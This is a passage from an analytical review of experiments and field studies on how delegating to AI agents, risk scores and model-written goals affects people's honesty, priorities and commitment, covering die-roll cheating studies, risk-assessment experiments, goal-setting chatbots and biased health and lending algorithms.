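Taken together, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people. With so few groups, chance could easily account for the difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.20). The results for groups of people also came from an earlier study by the same team, and in an older experiment with the same risk, only five of ten groups succeeded.

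Even if the effect is real, it could come from self-interest rather than greater concern for the other players. If all six give 2 units a round, each keeps 20. If the group misses the target, a player who gave nothing has 40 units and a 10% chance of keeping them, which is worth 4 on average. So a selfish player has good reason to help the group succeed when her contribution might be decisive. Among those who customised an agent, 41% chose rules that mainly made up for low contributions by others. Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider such strategies mostly selfish, because the player would let others contribute instead if they were willing.

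Beliefs could also explain why people chose generous agents. In the groups that combined people and agents, 80% of the people whose group failed thought that humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed slightly more. Someone who expects other agents to contribute little may choose a generous one to keep the group from failing, without any change in her aims.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device that holds people to a plan they might otherwise abandon. A player who acts in person may cooperate at first, then feel betrayed when somebody gives nothing and stop contributing, while the agent keeps contributing. If so, delegation would protect the player's original goal from a change of heart during the game, whereas Dewey expected people's aims to improve as they acted on them.

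### Deniability

Köbis and colleagues explain the cheating in their studies by how people feel about being dishonest. Most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, even if nobody will catch them. A participant who writes a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to state the lie herself, whereas one who turns a dial toward profit can deny, at least to herself, that she asked the machine to lie.

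This explanation does not require a participant's goal to change. Suppose that typing false numbers would trouble her as much as losing 30 cents. Cheating would gain her at most 25 cents, so she reports honestly. If turning a dial troubles her only as much as losing 10 cents, she can cheat and come out 15 cents ahead. She cares about money and a clear conscience as much as before, but cheating with the dial troubles her less. If she has instead come to think that honesty matters less when a machine makes the report, that is reweighting. Studies 1 and 2 cannot distinguish the two, because she would turn the dial in both cases.

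Experiments with human go-betweens support the idea that people use delegation in this way. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a study by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber in which people could choose someone else to divide money for them. They tended to choose whoever gave away the least, and recipients ended up with less than when people divided it themselves.

Other results fit the deniability explanation less well. People seem to use deniability when they have it, but not to seek it out. In Study 2, about half of participants chose to delegate, whether the machine had a dial or needed explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate with the dial, as they should if they wanted deniability. After Studies 3 and 4, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

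Deniability also doesn't explain why honesty fell when people gave explicit rules, since those rules left the machine nothing to decide. In Study 3, people could hint vaguely in a text box as easily as with a dial, yet cheating was no more common than with rules. Perhaps people find it harder to write a hint than to pick one from a menu. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, which should have shown whether the dial eased their consciences, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

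### Deciding in advance and the pull of an immediate reward

De Melo and colleagues explain the fairness by suggesting that people who plan for every situation look for a rule they can apply consistently, and find one in social norms. They cite Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues' review of many ultimatum experiments, in which people who decided in advance offered more and rejected unfair offers more often. But they also cite a study of two other games in which deciding in advance made no difference.

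In Köbis and colleagues' study, participants who wrote rules had to state a response to each possible roll before the machine reported anything. This is nearly the same procedure as in de Melo and colleagues' experiment without an agent. If deciding in advance generally strengthened social norms, these participants should have been at least as honest as those who reported roll by roll, but they were 20 points less honest. One possible reason is that a person has to tell each lie separately when she reports her own rolls, but writes a rule only once.

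In a related explanation, De Melo and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that programming a machine makes the short-term selfish reward stand out less, so people consider wider goals. A driver about to give way notices the delay, but someone who set her car's policy weeks earlier may have thought more about traffic. The shared-risk game fits this account, since a player with an agent never faces the temptation to keep 4 units in a particular round.

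It also fits the results from the dial, where the word "profit" was always visible in both versions of the labels. It fits the training-data results less well, because those participants saw only example rolls and reports, and half of them still chose a dishonest set.

The two groups of studies also differ in who loses. A proposer in the ultimatum game takes money from another player. Somebody who inflates a die roll takes a few cents from a research budget, and there is no other player to be fair to. This difference probably explains part of the conflict, but cheating did have a victim in the tax study, and people still asked for slightly more of it from a machine.

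An experiment could separate these explanations by swapping features between the designs. Proposers in the ultimatum game could instruct their agent with a dial from "be fair" to "maximize profit". If they became less generous than proposers who stated an exact offer, the cause would be either deniability or the word "profit", and repeating the test with neutral labels would show which. Experimenters could also change the die-roll task so that each extra cent comes from another participant. At most, the current evidence shows that the form of the instruction can matter far more than whether a machine receives it. Changing the form shifted honesty by up to 60 points in Studies 1 and 2, while changing the recipient shifted declared income by 2 points in Study 4.

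### Written instructions compared with past choices

People may also fail to say what they want even when they have nothing to hide. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent about a person's taste for risk. Participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote, in their own words, an instruction for an AI agent that would choose between new lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that these would serve as the test.

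For each of the 267 participants in the analysis, Ellis and Huang set up two agents on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5. One received the participant's 13 earlier choices and the other the written instruction. Participants had a reason to take both the choices and the instruction seriously, because either agent's decisions could determine their bonus.

An agent given a person's past choices predicted 74% of that person's new choices, and an agent given a written instruction predicted 71% (p < 0.001), a difference of less than half a question out of 13. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65%, so the past choices added 9 points and the instruction added 6. Two past choices were enough to match the written instruction if they came from the more difficult questions.

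This is evidence of mistranslation, because Ellis and Huang treat a participant's later choices as her goal, and her written instruction conveyed that goal less well than her earlier choices did. Better wording could have closed the gap. When Claude wrote an instruction from the same 13 choices, an agent using it predicted 73% of later choices, which was not significantly different from the result for an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for participants' instructions. Claude mentioned expected value more often, while participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning.

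Some people's preferences are harder to put into words than others'. In the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, someone who prefers M dollars for certain to an 80% chance of H dollars must have u(M) > 0.8u(H), where u is utility and winning nothing has a utility of zero. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of M and a 20% chance of H. She should still prefer M, because 0.25u(M) > 0.2u(H) is the same condition. Many people switch to H, a pattern the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such inconsistencies for each participant. Each one lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent given the instruction and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. For participants with no inconsistencies, the two agents were about equally accurate.

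The participants were poor judges of which method suited them. The choices worked better for 46% of them, the instruction for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick one agent, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were wrong. A library board might be just as confident in a badly worded instruction, and so see no reason to show the software its old order books instead.

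Ellis and Huang got similar results when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, though instructions that GPT wrote were no better than the participants' own. The choice of model can also determine whether an agent follows a person's instruction or her past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both followed the instruction 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT.

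Ellis and Huang cite Imas and colleagues (2025), who also found that people vary widely in how well they can state their preferences, and that these differences affect economic results when AI agents carry out decisions.

The gap between instructions and choices could also arise because the instructions describe what people want on reflection. A participant might write that the agent should always take the higher average payment because she thinks that is wise, and then choose a safe lottery out of nervousness. An agent that copied her choices would then copy her mistakes. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preference can be unclear when what she states differs from what she chooses, as happens with impatience or a wish to look good. Because all the participants wrote an instruction before they made the later choices, the experiment cannot show whether writing it changed what they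 wanted. Testing that would require a second group that went straight from the first 13 choices to the later ones.

### Whether a change would last

None of these experiments tracked people's goals after the task. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' dial group each set the dial once, for a gain of at most 25 cents, and answered a few questions. Even if they gave honesty less weight at that moment, they may have returned to their usual weights as soon as they closed the page. Replacement and disengagement, which might take years to develop in a library, were very unlikely to appear in such a short session.

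The tax study gives slight evidence that instructing a machine does not make people care less about honesty. Each participant acted for herself and through both kinds of agent in random order, so some had already instructed a machine when they declared their own income. If instructing it had this effect, the order should have mattered. Köbis and colleagues found no effect of order, though only minutes separated the tasks.

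A negotiation study by Mell, Lucas and Gratch comes closer to measuring a change in the person. They report that interacting with an artificial agent can change which tactics and norms people endorse, often dramatically. These endorsements are better evidence of people's goals than a single instruction is, though they may also reflect what people have just learned about which tactics work.

The die-roll task would suit a longer study. Experimenters could have people use the dial every week for several months and then ask them to report ten rolls themselves. In the original studies, about 95% of people were honest when they did this without having delegated before. If the rate were much lower among the long-term dial users, but stayed near 95% in a group that had spent the same months writing explicit rules, then using the dial would have made people less honest even when they weren't delegating.

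## Experiments in which a machine supplies the goal or the risk score

In the die-roll and ultimatum experiments, a person chose what to ask for and a machine did it. Machines can also contribute before a person decides or acts. In many American courts, software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss trial or be arrested again, and a judge then decides whether to release the defendant. Some AI products write personal goals that their users then have to pursue themselves. A risk score could change how much weight the judge gives risk, and a goal written by software could matter less to the person who has to pursue it.

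### Separating the estimate of risk from its weight

Suppose a judge detains more defendants after she starts to see risk scores. She may have learned that they pose more risk than she thought, which changes her beliefs but not her goal. Or she may now be willing to take away more liberty for the same reduction in risk, which is reweighting. Her decisions alone don't show which of these happened. Jennifer Skeem and colleagues faced this problem in a 2019 experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. With a risk score, the judges were more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one, but the experiment could not show whether the score had changed their estimates of risk or their priorities.

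*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to tell the two apart. Green and Chen recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed results from 2,140 of them. Of these, 1,040 read short profiles of people charged with felonies, and 1,100 read profiles of people applying for a government loan to improve their homes. A tutorial explained the trade-off in each decision. Detention prevents missed trials and new offences, but it takes away defendants' liberty and makes it harder for them to prepare a defence. Rejecting a loan avoids a possible default, but these loans are meant to help people on low incomes whom banks turn away.

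Some participants saw only a profile, and others also saw a score that gave the risk as a percentage in steps of ten and did not recommend a decision. In both groups, a quarter of the participants estimated the risk for 40 people, and the rest made decisions about 30 people. Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both, because a question about risk might make a participant pay more attention to risk. Instead, they averaged each group's estimates for each profile and treated that average as the risk that the group's decision-makers perceived.

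They then fitted an equation for the probability p that a participant detains the defendant or rejects the applicant:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁r + β₂A + β₃rA,

where r is the perceived risk, and A is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 if not. (The full version also allows for differences between participants, between profiles and between early and late decisions.) If the score only improves people's estimates, it changes r and nothing else, so β₂ and β₃ are both zero. A positive β₂ means that participants who see the score are harsher at every level of perceived risk. A positive β₃ means that their decisions depend more strongly on it.

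### Pretrial release

Participants who saw the score gave slightly lower estimates of defendants' risk, 38.9% on average instead of 40.6%, and their estimates were more accurate. They also detained fewer defendants before trial, 42.1% instead of 44.5%. But their decisions depended more on perceived risk. Each ten-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. If the participant had the score, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% was 6.3 percentage points less likely to be detained, while one with a perceived risk of 60% was 8.7 points more likely.

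This matters for racial disparity because participants perceived Black defendants as riskier on average than white defendants. To isolate the effect of the changed weight, Green and Chen used their fitted equations to run two simulations. In the first, the scores changed only participants' estimates of risk. In the second, the scores also changed the weight they gave to risk. The gap between Black and white detention rates was 5.6 percentage points in the first simulation and 7.5 in the second, an increase of about a third. The "1.9%" in the paper's summary is this difference in percentage points. Detention rates were lower for both races in the second simulation, but the gap widened because the rate fell by 4.9 points for white defendants and only 3.0 points for Black defendants.

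Reweighting may explain only part of the stronger response to risk, because the equation uses average estimates. Suppose every participant would detain anyone whose risk she puts above 50%. Without a score, estimates for a defendant might average 60% but range from 30% to 90%, so some participants would release him. If the screen showed a score of 60%, nearly everyone would settle near that figure and detain him. Likewise, if estimates for a defendant averaged 40%, showing that score would lead nearly everyone to release him. Decisions would follow average estimated risk more closely, although no participant had changed her rule. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, in which the scores made participants more confident in their estimates.

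### Home improvement loans

The loans results are harder to explain by closer agreement between participants. The score lowered average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but participants rejected about as many applicants with it (23.1%) as without it (22.1%, p = 0.16). They were much more likely to reject an applicant at the same perceived risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 18.8% with the score and 8.7% without it. If the score had only brought estimates closer together, participants should have rejected fewer applicants at such low levels of perceived risk.

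In the simulations, participants without scores rejected 22.2% of applicants. Scores that changed only the estimates would have reduced this to 14.9%, but the changed response to risk raised it to 23.2%. The paper's reported 8.3% fall in government aid is the difference between the last two figures, again in percentage points. Approvals fell from 85.1% to 76.8% of applicants, a relative fall of 9.8%. Compared with having no scores, approvals fell by only one point, so the main loss was the many additional loans that better information should have produced.

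Participants may have habitually rejected roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, whatever the actual risks. Lower risk estimates would then leave the number of rejections unchanged, and the equation would record this as greater aversion to risk. But these participants would never have given defaults a fixed weight, so the score would not have changed one. An experimenter could check this by telling participants without scores that fewer than one in five of these loans end in default. If they still rejected about 22% of applicants, individual scores would not be needed to explain the result.

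Green and Chen's experiment also doesn't show that the risk figure has to come from a machine to have its effect, because no group saw a human expert's estimate beside each profile. Such an estimate might have the same effect, since Green and Chen cite earlier studies in which people became less willing to take risks after being led to think about risk.

### A shift that participants did not report

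After making their decisions, participants answered questions about how such decisions should be made. Those who had seen the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, although they gave risk more weight in their own decisions. Seeing the score did not change how participants said decision-makers should rank risk and the other main considerations.

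This limits what anyone can learn by asking people whether they accept a trade-off. A library board that had knowingly reduced the weight it gives to large-print readers could defend that choice. But a board like Green and Chen's participants might sincerely deny having changed anything and be dismayed by its own purchasing records. Its dismay would look like a sign of mistranslation, even though the members' own choices had shifted.

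Participants had no training in law or lending. They spent about 19 minutes on the task and were paid three dollars, plus in some cases a small bonus for accurate estimates, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail. A layperson who has never thought about bail may not have decided how much weight to give liberty, so the score may have helped her form a view instead of changing one she had. An official who has made the same decision for years may keep weighing risk against liberty as she always has, or may distrust the software, as some real judges do when they detain people it rates as safe to release. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges and financial professionals are prone to many of the same biases as other people. That makes a similar shift among officials plausible, but does not show how large it would be or in which direction.

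### Goals written by a language model

A risk score leaves the person to choose what matters. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) had a machine make that choice as well for some participants. Early in 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions. Each participant wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to write three goals of their own or to receive three from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, which generated them from the participant's reflection alone.

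Both groups' goals were supposed to be "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and had to be 30 to 50 words long. Participants who received the model's goals had to retype them word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing. They could not edit a goal, refuse it or ask for another.

The model's goals fitted the checklist much better, averaging 4.69 out of 5 compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. Another language model gave these scores, but human raters who assessed 90 of the goals found a similar gap. Participants' own ratings mostly favoured the self-written goals. The table gives the averages of these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

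| Rating | Own goals | Model's goals | Own goals, two weeks later | Model's goals, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ("these are my goals") | 6.22 | 4.19 | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 5.67 | 4.35 |
| Confidence in achieving them | 5.70 | 4.98 | 5.22 | 4.55 |
| Importance ("what I truly want") | 6.30 | 4.92 | not asked | not asked |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | not asked | not asked |
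| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | not asked | not asked |

Chi and colleagues predicted that people would be at least as confident about the model's goals, because clear and well-structured goals usually seem more attainable. Participants rated those goals as easier but felt less able to achieve them. The small difference in clarity could easily be due to chance.

Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a follow-up survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those who had received the model's goals. People who had written their own goals also remembered them better, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which might have made them easier to recall.

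Participants reported their own actions, and the survey didn't measure how much they had done or whether they had achieved anything. It is easier to have acted on a loosely worded goal. Someone who wrote "get fitter" can count a single walk, while someone whose goal is to swim twice a week until June may not. People who chose their own goals could also pick something they were already doing. The difference of 26 percentage points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but part of it could come from differences in the goals rather than greater motivation.

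The gap in commitment did not grow over the two weeks. Commitment fell by 0.41 points among people with their own goals and by 0.05 among people with the model's. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to a floor effect, in which commitment to the model's goals was already too low to fall much. Yet commitment to those goals started at 4.53, above the middle of the scale. People were less committed to the model's goals as soon as they received them, and there is no sign that they gradually stopped caring.

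### Ownership as an explanation

Chi and colleagues conclude that psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, explains why the model's goals motivated people less. Earlier research suggests that people develop this feeling by controlling a thing, putting effort into it and knowing it well, all of which someone does when writing a goal.

They tested the explanation with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a remainder. Let a be the effect of receiving the model's goals on ownership. Let b be the difference in an outcome, such as commitment, that goes with one extra point of ownership among people in the same group. The indirect effect is ab, the remainder is c′, and in a linear model the total effect is

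c = c′ + ab.

For the five ratings other than ownership, the indirect effect through ownership was 84% to 108% of the total effect. (It can exceed 100% if the remainder has the opposite sign.) For taking action, it was only 32%. The indirect effect on taking action was 0.41 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with almost no effect through ownership or a large one. How well the goals fitted the checklist did not explain the gaps in commitment, importance or confidence.

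Random assignment lets us interpret a as a causal effect, but not b, because nobody assigned people to feel more or less ownership. Suppose a woman's reflection describes a bad year at work, and she receives the goal of finishing an accounting course by June. She has no interest in accounting, so she reports low ownership, and two weeks later she has not enrolled. Her low ownership predicts her inaction, but her lack of interest caused both. Chi and colleagues point out that they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act. That rules out inaction lowering the ownership ratings, but not a shared cause like this one.

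The ownership questions also partly measure where the goals came from, which the experimenters had decided. Participants had just copied out three goals that a machine had given them, so those who agreed that it was hard to think of the goals as "mine" may simply have been describing what had happened.

Before the reflection, participants filled in a questionnaire on self-efficacy, a person's general belief that she can manage what she sets out to do. Receiving the model's goals reduced ownership at every level of self-efficacy, but most among people who scored low. The loss of commitment through reduced ownership was 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy and 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above it. Self-efficacy made no significant difference to how much confidence people lost in achieving the particular goals.

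Chi and colleagues call this a paradox because they infer from other research that people with low self-efficacy are the most likely to want help with their goals. Their own participants had no choice about whether to receive help, and people who ask a machine for goals may be more willing to adopt the ones it gives them. Taking self-efficacy into account explained only 1.5% more of the variation in ownership and 0.7% more in commitment.

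### Chatbots that help people word their own goals

An AI system can help with a goal without choosing it. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, separated three kinds of help that a chatbot can give. They ran the experiment in December 2024 with 543 people in Britain, who each chose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language, and worked on it with one of five chatbots:

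- The control chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then recorded the answers.
- The guidance chatbot followed a fixed script that led people through the process in steps.
- The suggestion chatbot added examples that a language model had adapted to the person's goal.
- The feedback chatbot had no such examples, but asked about missing details, such as a date or a way to measure success.
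- The full chatbot combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

Feedback made the biggest difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, goals scored 2.15 for specificity with the control chatbot, 2.74 with guidance, 3.41 with feedback and 3.62 with the full chatbot. Adding suggestions to guidance brought no further improvement. Plans also improved, from 0.85 out of 4 with the control chatbot to 3.24 with the full one. Coders gave higher scores to plans that linked a specific action to a specific cue, such as going for a run after work on Tuesdays.

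But people who had used the full chatbot reported less intention to act on their plans than the control group (5.22 compared with 5.87, p = 0.005). This was an exploratory result from a single question asked straight after the session. Users of the scripted chatbot, which had no AI, scored 5.56, so about half of the difference appeared without AI. The results for commitment are unclear. Schimpf and colleagues write in their discussion that the more sophisticated chatbots reduced it, but their test of the full chatbot's overall effect was not significant (p = 0.127). The averages they report for the two groups, 3.96 and 4.22, are further apart than one would expect from that result.

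A person who has to name a date and a place may realise how much work her goal would take. If that is why her intention fell, she has better information about the same goal, and Dewey would say that she is learning what it involves. Schimpf and colleagues accept that a lower score could reflect a more accurate view of the effort required. They also suggest that the chatbot's questions made people feel less free. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give the control group a realistic account of the effort and see whether their intention fell as much as the chatbot group's.

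*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a separate two-week trial in which working adults in Britain and the United States were asked to set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals without help. Another first answered written questions about their background, priorities and what gave them energy. A third discussed similar topics with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and helped them formulate their goals.

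The analysis includes 323 of the 517 people who started. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their progress at 3.02 without help, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with the coach. The coach did better than no help (p = 0.016), but not significantly better than the questionnaire (p = 0.54). Neither commitment nor self-concordance differed significantly between the groups. Self-concordance measures how far people pursue a goal because they enjoy or value it, rather than out of guilt or outside pressure.

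People who had talked to Leon felt more accountable for their progress, as though somebody would check on them. In the mediation analysis, this feeling accounted for a gain of 0.15 points over the questionnaire. But the total difference between the two groups was about 0.11 points and could be due to chance, so the trial did not establish the advantage that the analysis was meant to explain. The questionnaire group may also have been unusually persistent, because 53 people left it before finishing the first session, which the app made last at least 20 minutes.

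If accountability helps, it helps without making people want the goal more. Someone who works on her CV because Leon will ask about it has an extra reason to act, but that reason may disappear when Leon stops asking.

The conversation also changed what people chose. With Leon, 40.3% of goals had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13.2% without help and 10.6% with the questionnaire. The designers had told Leon to act as a career coach but to follow participants who cared more about something else. A man who came to plan a promotion might therefore have left with a plan to spend more time with his children. He may have wanted that all along, or he may have formed the wish while he talked. The trial cannot show which happened because it did not record anyone's goals beforehand.

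### Whether authorship or content lowers commitment

In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the model both chose and worded the goals. Low commitment could therefore arise because people care less about goals they did not write, or because they did not much want what the model picked. Only the first would be disengagement. If the goals failed to express what people wanted, the problem was mistranslation, and it made sense to neglect them.

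Several results suggest that the content of the model's goals lowered people's sense of ownership. The model had to infer what people wanted next from their reflections on the past year, which did not have to mention it. People rated its goals 4.92 out of 7 for reflecting "what I truly want", compared with 6.30 for their own. For a rough comparison, Chi and colleagues cite work by Fiona Draxler and others in which AI help reduced people's sense of owning a text by about 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 1.38 for goals. Content may explain part of this difference, since people who ask for help with a text usually know what they want it to say. But personal goals also matter more to people than most texts do, which may explain some of it too.

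Schimpf and colleagues' experiment with five chatbots gives a closer comparison, because participants kept their own goals and the full chatbot helped only with the details. Commitment was about 0.4 standard deviations lower than in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if it was real, it was smaller than the gap of 1.19 in Chi and colleagues' experiment. People therefore probably disengaged much less, if at all, from goals they had chosen themselves than Chi and colleagues' figures suggest.

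Writing one's own goals may still have some effect. People remembered goals better when they had written them themselves, and they might work harder for goals they had put effort into. Chi and colleagues recommend that software revise a person's draft instead of writing one for her, but they did not test this.

An experiment could separate the effects of content and authorship by varying who chooses the aim and who words it. One participant might write "see my sister more" and have a model expand it into a dated goal, while another received those words as the model's suggestion and wrote the full goal herself. Content would be responsible if commitment stayed high whenever people chose the aim, and authorship would be responsible if commitment fell whenever the model did the wording. A further group should receive goals from a human coach who had read the same reflections. Without that group,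 an effect of authorship would show only that people care less about goals they didn't write themselves, which they already had reason to suspect from goals set by managers and parents.

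## Field studies of organisations that turned their aims into targets for software

Managers who buy software have to choose its goal themselves, whereas the experimenters had chosen it for their participants. In a company or a court, several people with different interests usually make this choice together, and their staff may then work under it for years. Field researchers can observe this, but they can rarely change one factor at a time.

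### How a car-loan business chose its target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew on six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The target then changed four times:

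- Business staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the person could get a loan, because dealers wanted leads that brought them business.
- Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the business staff and the data scientists agreed to predict which dealer would lend to which person.
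- The data scientists found that they could not do this, because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The business staff then asked whether software could predict credit scores instead. CarCorp had approximate scores for about 10% of its leads, and federal law barred it from getting exact ones without each person's consent.
- The approximate scores came in ranges, such as 476–525, that differed from one supplier to another. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, business analysts pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The target became whether a person's score was above 500.

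Too many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, where the models did little better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team decided not to buy a commercial dataset whose value it could not judge in advance. The project stopped about two months later.

The last two changes affected who might reach a lender. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, almost everyone would have had some chance. With the threshold, people below 500 might have had none, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before. But matching would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. CarCorp's staff did not openly debate these consequences. They changed the target because of the data they had and the cost of getting more.

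Passi and Barocas conclude that CarCorp's goal stayed recognisably similar while its practical meaning changed. One analyst, for example, blamed the failure on the difficulty of distinguishing between people with low scores, not on the difficulty of defining a good lead. That might be an early sign that the target was replacing the goal. But in the same interview he explained that dealers would leave if CarCorp sent them people who could not get loans, and a week earlier the project manager had still described the aim as keeping customers. Both men spoke after the project had stopped. Nobody at CarCorp seems to have wanted scores above 500 for their own sake. The target also never went into use, so the staff had no time to grow attached to it.

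### A health programme that used cost to measure need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a target already in use in American hospitals. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. At the large teaching hospital in the study, the software automatically selected patients scoring in the top 3%. It also referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

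The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Sicker people usually cost more, and insurers already record costs. The score predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, they found that at the score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

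The software predicted cost accurately but treated Black patients as healthier than they were, because they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. To explain the difference, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to mistrust and bias in dealings between Black patients and doctors.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, which is closer to what a software company could do. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The group chosen by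 chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of the hospital's total spending, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by cost.

Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of them would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, demanding that the company either prove the product did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," according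 to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

If the hospital wanted to help its sickest patients, this is mistranslation, and the manufacturer's willingness to change the target fits that interpretation. However, the programme was partly meant to save money, so a hospital that ranked patients by cost may have been pursuing something it wanted. Total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. They prevent emergencies, so the cost of avoidable emergency visits and hospital stays might have been a better target.

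There is some evidence of replacement in the wider industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. A hospital that relied on this comparison would have bought a good cost model, however it defined need. But the study has no record of what the hospital wanted before it bought the software, so it cannot show that the hospital's goal had changed.

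### Risk scores and a judge in Wisconsin

Unlike cost, the risk measured by a pretrial score is something that judges are supposed to consider anyway. The score may still make them give risk more weight, as it did for the laypeople in Green and Chen's experiment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested this kind of score in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin.

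The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates arrested people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and, separately, on their risk of committing a new crime, and it adds a flag for the risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. In an experiment, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even, which made the assignment effectively random. The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same experiment, notes that this choice does not determine whether someone gets out of jail before trial.

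In about 1,890 cases from the first year, the judge gave signature bonds to 74.4% of people with the PSA and 74.8% without it. The rate was higher with the PSA for women (84% compared with 79%) and slightly lower for men (72% compared with 74%), but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

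Greater strictness towards risky men would fit Green and Chen's result, but leniency towards women at all levels of risk would not. The small overall effect does not rule out a change in weights either, because in Green and Chen's loans experiment lower risk estimates and a harsher response to risk almost cancelled each other out. The Wisconsin trial did not record how risky the judge thought each person was, so its results cannot show whether risk estimates or responses to risk changed.

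The judge may have had less to learn from a score than laypeople do. A police affidavit described each arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the person's record, job and family. State law also required the judge to consider both kinds of risk along with ties to the community. A score might matter more in Utah, where judges make the first decision from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, for which the researchers obtained the documents the judges had seen.

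### Kentucky's return to earlier habits

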